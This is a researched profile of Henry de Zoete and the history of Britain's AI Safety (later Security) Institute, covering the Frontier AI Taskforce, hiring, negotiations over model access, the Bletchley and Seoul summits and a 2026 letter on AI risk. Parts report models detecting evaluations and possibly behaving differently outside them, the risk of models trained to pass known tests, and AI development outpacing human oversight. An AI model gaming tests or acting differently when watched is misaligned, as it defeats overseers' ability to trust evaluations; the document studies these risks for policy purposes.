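# Henry de Zoete and the building of AI safety expertise in the British government

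## Who is Henry de Zoete, and why did Downing Street take up frontier AI risk in 2023?

Henry de Zoete is a British entrepreneur and government adviser who runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's team for testing advanced AI. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI says it studies what advanced AI can do and what effects it has, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. De Zoete became Director in August 2026. He replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim head, who was returning to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

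The post matters beyond Britain. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess the safety of Claude Mythos when the American company Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release. De Zoete had earlier been the prime minister's adviser on AI, in the months when the institute took shape.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can escape its developers' control or help someone mount a biological or cyber attack. State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do. For frontier AI, that depends on whether the government has its own people and tools for running evaluations or has to rely on what companies say about their models.

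The word "frontier" gained ground in 2023 as part of an argument about whom to regulate. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, set out the reasoning. The computing power behind the best models was growing about fourfold a year, so governments could confine themselves to a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied that this would centralise power and direct effort towards speculative dangers. (Anderljung was himself lead author of a 2023 paper on frontier regulation, so the history is partly an insider's.)

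### Career and dates of office

De Zoete came to AI from politics and consumer start-ups, and his published biographies mention no technical research. According to his official government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he was a special adviser (a minister's political appointee) at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013. He worked there for Michael Gove, then became digital director of Vote Leave, which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) recounts that in both jobs he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser.

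In 2014 he co-founded The Big Deal, which used technology to let consumers bargain collectively over household bills, and in 2018 he co-founded Look After My Bills, which switched customers between energy deals automatically. Look After My Bills won £120,000 for a 3% stake on the BBC programme *Dragons' Den*, which valued it at £4 million, and the price comparison group GoCo bought it in 2019. He has since invested his own money in more than a hundred start-ups.

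He returned to government in May 2020 as a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board, an appointment that ended in August 2024 (Cabinet Office, 2025). Non-executives advise and scrutinise a department from outside its management, and his role was not an AI policy job. When the Cabinet Office reappointed him in July 2023, it described his work as focusing particularly on digital transformation, human resources and efficiency.

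According to his official biography, de Zoete "led the UK's AI strategy" at No 10, work that included the founding of the institute. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* makes much the same claim. But the institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. If de Zoete had been in Downing Street by then, he might have helped to conceive the taskforce.

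De Zoete was not officially advising Downing Street on AI when the Taskforce was designed in spring 2023. The Cabinet Office's (2023) register of board members' interests lists him as paid AI adviser to the prime minister and deputy prime minister "from June 2023". That date fits with *Directorate Change* (2023), a notice to investors in which the model-train maker Hornby announced on 9 June that he would step down from its board at the end of the month to do the Downing Street job full-time. He could have given informal advice earlier, but TIME credits Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with helping to design the Taskforce.

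So the claim in the biographies is plausible for the institute of November 2023 and much less so for the Taskforce. "Led" also needs care when applied to the Bletchley Park summit, because in August 2023 the government put Clifford and a former diplomat, Jonathan Black, in charge of preparing it, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). De Zoete was the prime minister's adviser throughout that period, and public accounts do not make clear how the three men divided the work.

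He served as Britain's co-lead negotiator for the AI summit in Seoul before leaving Downing Street in July 2024, the month Rishi Sunak's Conservatives lost the general election. He then became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford.

In March 2026 the Labour government brought de Zoete back as a part-time investment and AI adviser in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). His brief was mostly to attract investment. "I'm hopeful I can help make Britain the place for tech and AI," he wrote on X. Trendall notes that this was a civil service post, as his Downing Street job had been, and that DSIT did not answer when asked whether it had advertised the role. Five months later he moved to the AI Security Institute, which had been set up within DSIT. Nate Burnikell joined alongside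 him as chief strategy officer. In November 2026 the two wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its Directors.

### British AI policy before April 2023

For years before ChatGPT, British politicians who thought about AI focused mostly on bias, privacy and the power of large technology companies. Ritchie and colleagues cite a House of Lords committee that in 2018 judged many of the hopes and fears about AI to be "out of kilter with reality" and the true risks "far more mundane". The same committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, but it did not take place. Boris Johnson, as prime minister, spoke to the United Nations in 2019 of "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy immediately followed. His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 was a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". It covered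 catastrophic risk in a section at the end, as a matter for future work.

By 2022 ministers had decided that existing regulators would lightly oversee the uses of AI in their own sectors, and that nobody would regulate the models themselves. This makes sense if AI is a collection of narrow tools, since a medical regulator can judge a diagnostic program and a financial regulator can judge a lending one. But a model that writes code, answers chemistry questions and drafts letters belongs to no single sector, and it is hard to see which regulator would have been responsible for finding out whether it was dangerous. The regulators were short of expertise even to oversee narrow tools. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, pointed to their lack of AI knowledge, poor coordination and tight resources.

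OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak became prime minister. His government acknowledged in a March 2023 white paper that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, might disrupt the sector-by-sector approach. Ministers still thought it "premature" to regulate them and feared stifling innovation. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, thought the plan amounted to "toothless exhortation".

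The Taskforce that followed in April, with £100 million, was at first largely a growth project. Its stated purpose was to secure "sovereign capabilities" and the wide adoption of safe and reliable models, with investment in public procurement and infrastructure. From the beginning, the government also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer" for safety, but Ritchie and colleagues date the decisive shift towards safety to June, when Sunak appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the Taskforce. De Zoete started work the same month.

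### What the government lacked

Private companies were building frontier AI, so officials could not see its progress from the inside as they had with the first nuclear weapons, which governments built. Clifford told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with one another but, until 2023, none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials also could not easily check the companies' claims, because tests for dangerous capabilities had been possible only inside the firms that made the models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Those firms had a commercial reason to press ahead whatever the tests found.

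Britain had little legal power over the companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent. Ritchie and colleagues argue more broadly that Britain has neither Washington's direct influence over the industry nor the European Union's power to shape markets. Expertise was therefore one of the few means of influence available to it. People inside the government made a similar argument to TIME, saying that democratic countries needed the technical ability to audit advanced AI if they hoped to influence the big decisions about it.

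### Sunak's reasons

De Zoete appears to have published no account of why Downing Street acted in 2023, so the reasons on record are mainly Sunak's. Sunak gave his fullest account in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the podcast Tools and Weapons. He traced his decision to a conversation with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom he met on 24 May 2023 (*PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). He recalled them saying that their technology was improving at a speed that surprised them, and that its risks would arrive while he was in office. The next day he told his team, "We need to do something about this."

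This cannot explain the Taskforce, which was already a month old. It may explain the summit and the turn to safety in June, though other accounts differ on who persuaded whom. TIME's sources recalled that Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself, and that he invited them to a summit Britain was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued Britain could lead one. Sunak also gave his account three years later, while advising both Microsoft and Anthropic.

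He told Smith that private companies were developing this technology, so governments had to deal with them directly. But companies could not be left "marking their own homework", and institutions that answer to voters should do the checking. A government body could also draw on what the intelligence and defence services know about weapons and cyber attacks, which an outside auditor could not easily do.

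Sunak did not want that body to be a regulator. He thought the companies would share unreleased models with people who were "technically at their level" and not looking for reasons to act against them. He also argued that safety work would protect growth, because a serious accident would turn the public against AI and lead politicians to overreact with cumbersome rules.

Some of this was certainly in his mind at the time. At the Royal Society in London, shortly before the November 2023 summit, he observed that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and he used the same phrase about homework. He also asked how ministers could write sensible laws for a technology that "we don't yet fully understand". On this view, the government should hold off on legislation and hire people who could help it understand the technology. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman,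 found this approach unconvincing. He argued after the summit that if the government believed AI posed grave risks to national security, it should place binding requirements on the companies.

National self-interest is also a well-supported explanation. Ritchie and colleagues describe Britain as "seeking a global role" when it convened the summit, and they place Sunak's interest in technology in the context of weak productivity, stagnant business investment and a search for new sources of growth. In June 2023 Sunak said openly that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and told a technology conference that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". Even in the 2026 interview, he began by saying he had been keen for Britain to position itself well.

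The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much each mattered. National advantage explains the Taskforce as first announced, and much of the appeal of a summit, well, but it seems to explain what the Taskforce became less well. A prime minister who wanted only prestige could have hosted the summit without also paying for a team of specialists whose test results, as TIME notes, are often not made public.

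## How did the government build its own team for testing frontier AI?

The Taskforce had £100 million but no chair or research team when the government announced it on 24 April 2023. Ministers intended the money for both safety work and pilots of AI in public services, but gave no breakdown between the two. They expected the first pilots within six months, according to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. They separated the two jobs only in November, when the new institute took over the safety research and officials elsewhere in DSIT kept the rest. The £100 million that TIME later gave as the institute's funding was therefore originally meant for both.

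### A mandate borrowed from the Vaccine Taskforce

Ministers modelled the team on the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. They put an outsider, Ian Hogarth, in charge, with a direct line to the prime minister and "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly, according to the UK Government's June announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth knew the industry because he invested in it, but his investments also created a conflict of interest. He had been an early backer of Anthropic, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Anthropic's models were among those he would be testing. He agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for testing their safety.

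His freedom was limited because the Treasury kept its usual controls over spending, DSIT's top civil servant still had to account for the money, and ministers still answered to Parliament, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). Hogarth needed someone who could get decisions through that system, and Sunak released Ollie Ilott, a senior official in his private office, to be the Taskforce's director. Hogarth announced the appointment on 7 September, the day the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

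The comparison with vaccines was weaker than it sounds, because vaccine makers wanted to sell to the government and AI companies didn't need to. The Taskforce was also asking AI companies to let it look for faults in their most valuable products.

### Hiring on government pay

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to advise the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. Hogarth tracked progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI and published the total in his progress reports.

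| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | more than 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | more than 30 | not given |

The measure is odd because one veteran counts for as much as several younger engineers, and the total is a poor guide to whether the team can test a model well. Still, it is clear enough that the total grew and that growth slowed after the summit. In February, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that he was aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024.

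Pay was an obstacle to hiring. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report in October 2023. The institute's first job adverts offered between £85,000 and £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. Those salaries were high for the civil service but low for the industry. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, took what the TIME journalist Perrigo called "a big pay cut" when she joined in October 2023. By 2026 the maximum salary outside the most senior posts had risen only to £145,000, and The Star found that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages.

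Clifford thought researchers joined because the institute offered an unusually direct connection between their work and its effects. He said in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that the institute's narrow focus and the removal of some usual public sector barriers had spared them much of the friction people expect from government. He also thought that good early hires attracted others. Hogarth gave the example of a potential recruit who told him in July 2023 that he might get some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director the following February.

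Civil service hiring rules were another difficulty. By law, civil service jobs must normally be filled through open competition, but top AI researchers are used to starting a job about a week after applying. The institute raised this problem with the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, in 2024, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission used its legal power to make exceptions and tried out "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for certain types of role if it gave them technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the results, the Commission let the institute hire more people this way. Both bodies have a stake in the scheme and describe it as a success, but neither has published figures on how much time it saved.

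Hogarth also brought in expertise from outside organisations. The non-profit ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to find out whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and the security firm Trail of Bits worked on cyber attacks. The Taskforce had 11 such partners by the end of October, according to Hogarth (2023), and more than 20 by February. Using partners was probably the only way to have any results ready for a summit five months after he started. The early team was therefore partly a network of contractors and academics, some of whom soon left. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped to plan the research programme, went back to academic work after about six months.

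### The negotiation over access

The team could test an unreleased model only if its developer allowed it. According to TIME, the companies' promise to allow such testing grew out of Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023.

Two people told TIME that Sunak wanted to know at that meeting why his visitors had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. All three did sign such a statement, but the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center must have needed some time to collect and verify so many signatures, so the executives may have signed before the meeting and Sunak may have heard about it. Or TIME's sources, speaking more than a year later, may have confused two separate events. The joint statement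 by Sunak and the executives, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, confirms that they discussed "existential threats". It records an agreement to work closely with the Taskforce but does not mention access to models.

Sunak made the promise public about three weeks later at London Tech Week, announcing that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, described this as early access to new models. But the two sides had negotiated only the wording, according to TIME, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant.

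Access to the models could have meant several things. The companies might hand over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which would let officials run it, alter it and examine its inner workings. They might put a copy on government computers secure enough for questions about classified weapons research. Or they might only send a link to a model running on their own machines, where their staff could watch the tests.

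The government asked the companies for their models' weights, and the companies refused. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also feared that if they gave the weights to one government, others would demand the same, including undemocratic ones. Relations became strained. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. They concluded that keeping good relations with the companies mattered more than winning the argument, because they would have no models to test without the companies' goodwill.

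If a company knew which questions the government asked, it could train its model to pass those tests while the dangerous behaviour remained. So the companies agreed not to log the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models, and would use stand-ins instead. Irving gave the example of asking about a harmless virus. He reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with that virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

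This is a sensible workaround. It gives a good indication of a model's general laboratory skill, but it is less informative about knowledge specific to one pathogen and can't show whether the model would refuse the real request.

Clifford described the deal a little differently. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records him telling MPs on 8 November that the institute had "logging-free access", which he explained as a guarantee that its inputs would not go into any future version of a model. That is a narrower promise than keeping no record, since a company could store the inputs without training on them. The agreements are not public, so it is hard to know which description is more accurate.

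He also told MPs that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. Testers need at least a chatbot if people will use the model through one, the ability to retrain it if customers will be able to do so on their own data, and the full model if the company plans to publish the weights. By that standard, the Taskforce had no strong claim to the weights of models that OpenAI or Anthropic meant to keep private. But the principle covers misuse by outsiders better than it covers hidden faults in the model itself, which researchers may be able to find only by looking inside. The 2023 request for weights looks premature rather than pointless, since TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute did not yet have the expertise or infrastructure for such work. Irving told the magazine that "we will ask again, more intensely" if the institute ever needed the weights.

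Progress on model access was also slower than the government's public statements suggested. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", but at the end of October he wrote that the Taskforce was still working with them to secure it.

### What the Bletchley summit produced

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Clifford, who led the negotiations, later described the summit to ChinaTalk as having two layers, a "thin" one for the whole world and a "thick" one for the West.

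Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government (2023) called a consensus on AI's opportunities and risks and on the need to work together on frontier safety. It committed them to little, and Clifford told MPs that the negotiators had to keep it fairly general. He still thought it was worth having in writing, because China felt behind in AI at the time and might not have signed later. The same countries backed a scientific report on the state of the evidence, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the new institute as its secretariat.

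Nine companies agreed with a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, to work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Clifford argued that the earlier approach to testing could not last. OpenAI had no serious competitor when it spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, he said, but every month of testing would now lose it customers. The agreement was voluntary. Sunak said "binding requirements" would probably be necessary in time, but that for the moment it was better to move quickly without laws, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

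The institute opened on the second day. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said this put the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would evaluate models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not be a regulator or certify any model as safe. It would have priority on the new public supercomputers, because researchers outside the companies had far less computing power than those inside.

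The AI Safety Institute was described as permanent, but neither its funding nor its legal status guaranteed that. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, but only if the institute could show that it still needed the money, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). No act of Parliament set up the institute, so a later government could have closed it without changing the law. A year later, the government was still only planning to give it a statutory footing, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*.

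### Frontier risks and present harms

Some critics thought this effort was going to the wrong problems. Gina Neff, who directed the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, wanted help for people to learn to use AI, stronger regulators in each sector and proper legislation. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) wrote that these were not on the summit's agenda, "but they are the policies that people care about". Others doubted the extreme risks themselves. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out that shortages of energy and water would limit how far AI could advance.

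Critics also complained about the power the summit gave a handful of rich companies by seating them beside governments. Some suspected that those companies favoured regulation because it would keep out smaller rivals. Advocates of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for anyone to use, worried that a few American firms would end up controlling the technology.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defended the Bletchley summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that the people who built the internet never had such a conversation about security, and that everyone has suffered for it since. He thought the realistic alternative was no summit at all, and that China would have to sign any worthwhile global rules. But he agreed with much of the criticism. He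 recalled that governments had worried about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He feared that talk of extinction could have the same effect, and he took seriously the danger that big companies would capture regulation.

Clifford answered that the summit had covered both. It had sessions on bias, discrimination and threats to elections, and he rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks, arguing that much more powerful models were only a year away. The Institute for Government, a think tank, approved of Sunak's wish to understand the facts before choosing solutions but saw gaps in his approach.

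The team's later actions are better evidence than the agenda, and they partly support Neff. Hogarth recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI's social harms, in October 2023, but by February she had stepped back from the role, partly to concentrate on other projects. He quickly replaced that expertise by hiring the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead work on societal impacts, which he listed among the institute's four areas of testing. But the institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, and included nothing on societal impacts.

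There is a reasonable case for that order of priorities, because only a government can test models against secret knowledge of weapons, while universities can study bias without government help. This answers the charge that the institute chose the wrong work, but not Neff's broader point that ministers had put their energy into a summit and a laboratory while the regulators responsible for everyday uses of AI remained weak.

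### From promises to tests, and on to Seoul

In February 2024 Hogarth announced that the institute had begun testing models before their release. That spring a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety relayed a report by Politico that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) is consistent with this. In it, Hogarth mentioned tests on a single frontier model before its deployment and promised to share more later. He did not name the model, but it may well have been Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later found that the institute had tested before release. Pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 followed later in 2024. The companies largely gave access eventually, but for the first six months after Bletchley, what Clifford had called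 a "landmark agreement" seems to have produced very little of it.

In April 2024 the institute signed an agreement with its American counterpart to make their testing compatible. In May it announced a partnership with Canada and an office in San Francisco. It also released Inspect, the software it had built for running evaluations, for free so that anyone could use or check its methods.

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul that month, with de Zoete as Britain's co-lead negotiator. The negotiators went into more detail than they had at Bletchley. Sixteen companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models. Twenty-eight international partners agreed that, without suitable protections, frontier models should not have certain capabilities, including the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons or to evade human oversight. They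 did not agree on specific thresholds for these capabilities, and six months later Ilott and Leung were still working on them with other governments and the industry.

### Who did what

De Zoete's official biography says he "led" Britain's AI strategy from Downing Street, but several other people have strong claims to parts of that work. Clifford writes on his website that he led the design of the Taskforce and then the preparations and negotiations for Bletchley. The record supports both claims. The government named him in April 2023 as its adviser on developing the Taskforce, and TIME credits him with leading the summit negotiations. He worked on the summit for only ten weeks, plus two to hand over, and then returned to his company.

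Hogarth turned the plan into an organisation, doing much of the recruiting with Rajkumar's help and serving as its public face throughout. Ilott ran the civil service side, and Hogarth compared his energy to that of General Groves, the army officer who directed the Manhattan Project. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ollie Ilott* calls him "a founding Director" of the institute. Leung became chief technology officer and took charge of designing the evaluations.

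De Zoete's contribution is less clear. Hogarth thanked many people in his four progress reports but did not name him. This is weak evidence that de Zoete played little part, because a prime minister's advisers usually work out of public view, and Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to DSIT. De Zoete had also just become Sunak's AI adviser when a small team in Downing Street was working out what "early or priority access" meant. He was probably on that team, but TIME does not name its members.

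## What has de Zoete said about government capability and AI risk?

In March 2026 a government spokesperson called de Zoete "one of the UK's leading voices on AI", according to Trendall. But he seems to have made only three public statements on AI from 2023 to 2026: some brief remarks in The Spectator, a post on X and a letter that he signed with a colleague. No article, podcast or recorded talk of his on the subject has come to light, nor has any public statement on it from his year in Downing Street.

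The earliest record is from 11 November 2024, four months after de Zoete left No 10, when he was a senior adviser at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, listed him as a speaker at a round table on how well companies were keeping their voluntary AI commitments. His opinion would be useful because he had helped to negotiate the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies made such commitments. But the Forum's page on him, *Henry De Zoete*, gives only the session's title and not what he said.

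He still held the Oxford post when he spoke to The Spectator in February 2026. In March, when he joined DSIT as investment and AI adviser, he wrote on X that the government "has made great strides on AI and tech". In both statements he discussed national strength and investment and did not mention any danger from AI. He seems to have said nothing in public about AI risk until November, when he had been Director of the institute for three months.

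### The Spectator remarks

In The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026), de Zoete credited the Labour government with "genuine strides" and called Britain "the world's no. 3 AI power". He said "we have the best technical team in any government in the West", which he attributed to the institute. But he said Britain needed to do more because AI moves extremely fast, and that "the sovereignty of the UK depends on it".

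There is some evidence for the strides. An audit in January 2026 found that the government had delivered 75% of the proposals in its year-old AI action plan. Third place is plausible too, but the leaders are far ahead. Britain's data centres had a combined operating capacity of 1.8 gigawatts in 2025, while individual American companies were building ten or so centres of 5 gigawatts each.

The claim about the technical team is harder to check, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of governments' AI teams. De Zoete also had a stake in the claim, since he had helped set up the team. The institute was the only body outside America with access to Claude Mythos, which is good evidence that it was ahead of its European counterparts, but not that it was ahead of the American government's testers. Even if de Zoete was right, the best team in any Western government could still be well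 behind the companies whose models it tests.

The step to sovereignty is the weakest part of the argument, partly because de Zoete did not say what he meant by the word. Other people in the same article had different things in mind. An American guest at a dinner with a minister warned that, without its own AI, Britain could find key technology "turned off" in a crisis. Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, was thinking about leverage over Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, which he thought would take "twenty global-scale technology companies in Europe and the UK". Sovereignty could also mean that a government can judge for itself whether a model is dangerous.

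The institute helps with the last of these. But its testers could not keep a hospital's software running if an American supplier withdrew it, and they don't create large British companies. Their independence of judgement is also limited, because they can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. So a strong technical team does little to secure the kind of sovereignty the dinner guest was worried about. Britain would need computing power, cheap energy and companies of its own to achieve that. De Zoete may well have thought so too, since his job the following month was to attract investment. A journalist may have shortened his answer.

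"Depends" is also a strong word, because Britain buys much important technology from abroad, including defence equipment, and remains sovereign. Dependence becomes a serious threat if the supplier can cut off the product overnight and the buyer has no substitute. AI could reach that point if public services came to rely on one or two foreign models, but it is much harder to argue that it had done so by February 2026.

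### Adopting AI or training it

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, took a position that seems opposite to de Zoete's. In a report that The Spectator quotes, it argued that Britain "cannot and should not try to compete" in training frontier models because the race consumes too many resources. It recommended using AI widely in health, education, government, defence and science.

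De Zoete did not say that Britain should train a frontier model of its own, so the two views do not necessarily conflict. The think tank also cared about sovereignty. Keegan McBride, the report's lead author, told the magazine that Britain needed enough computing power at home to keep its own systems running if it lost access to foreign suppliers. He thought Britain was doing well on talent but lacked energy, capital and computing power.

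They are still in tension, because the more widely hospitals and the armed forces adopt American models, the more Britain has to lose if an American company or president cuts off access. McBride's domestic computers would solve only part of the problem, since a data centre in Britain is not much use without a model that its owner has the right to run. Britain could use models whose developers publish the weights, or smaller ones trained in Britain, and accept that they might be less capable. Whether they would be good enough depends on how far they lag behind the best models, which in the article neither de Zoete nor the think tank addressed.

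De Zoete also spoke of "the AI dilemma". The journalist, not de Zoete, explained the phrase as a choice between committing fully to AI, which would anger MPs and voters who want the money spent elsewhere, and failing to act, which would harm the country. The warning about a political backlash is convincing, since the polling firm Focaldata found that only 12% of voters felt AI sovereignty was urgent to them, though it expected a major cyberattack to change that.

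The part about money is less convincing. Private investors had promised £28 billion for four of the government's AI growth zones and £8.2 billion for a fifth, while the government had not yet spent any of its own £500 million fund for British AI start-ups. Electricity was scarcer than money. British industry paid about four times as much for it as American industry did, and any grid connection given to a data centre was unavailable to a wind farm. The hard choice in early 2026 was therefore at least as much between AI and climate policy as between AI and other public spending.

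The article's most dramatic line came from Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, not from de Zoete. Law argued on a blog that a government which really expected AI to surpass humans in every area by 2030 "would be treating it like a national emergency". The magazine later printed a version of this near the top of the article without attributing it to anyone.

### The letter of November 2026

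On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent a four-page letter about AI risk to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The quotations from it here come from press reports and the passages Burnham read out to MPs. Because the two signed it on behalf of the institute, it is better evidence of the institute's view than of de Zoete's own.

They begin their argument by saying that AI companies already use AI "to build their next models", with "evidence that this is accelerating development". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two figures that the companies reported. Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

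Both figures suggest rapid change, but nobody outside the companies has audited them. The OpenAI figure measures how much the company used its agents, not how much the agents discovered. It is also unclear what it means for AI to "lead" a piece of research.

Taken to its limit, this trend would end in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether AI could ever do the work alone. The work that humans still do, such as choosing which questions are worth asking, may be the hardest to automate. But a rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast enough that it would be unwise to rely on this.

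The letter also covered how quickly AI is improving at cyber attacks. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks nearly three times as long in a year, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long. This is strong evidence, from the government's own tests, that a dangerous skill is growing quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can do research or whether people will lose control of it.

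De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. They warned that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that the same methods would be good enough for much more powerful AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). One reason for concern is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did in 85% of the institute's runs, according to Faisal. A model that detects a test may behave differently elsewhere, which makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring.

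De Zoete and Burnikell then combined the two trends, writing that AI systems might take over more of AI development and speed it up "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens". They "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control" it. None of the passages that Burnham or the press quoted gives a probability or a date for this.

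Their last point is the most important for policy. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way", they wrote, in a passage quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*. If they are right, a government that waits for proof will act too late. A sceptic could fairly reply that the warning is hard to refute, since a lack of evidence today would not count against it. The best answer is to watch for earlier signs, such as the share of research that AI leads. Three years after the Taskforce began, the government could measure for itself how good a model was at hacking, but it still relied on the developers to find out how quickly AI was taking over their research.

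### Burnham's response

Burnham made the letter public the day after it was dated, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair Commons select committees. The transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows that he read out the passage on recursive self-improvement and the conclusion about control, keeping the words "highly uncertain" in both. Between the two he added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are Burnham's own. He also said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", a much more definite claim than anything quoted from de Zoete and Burnikell.

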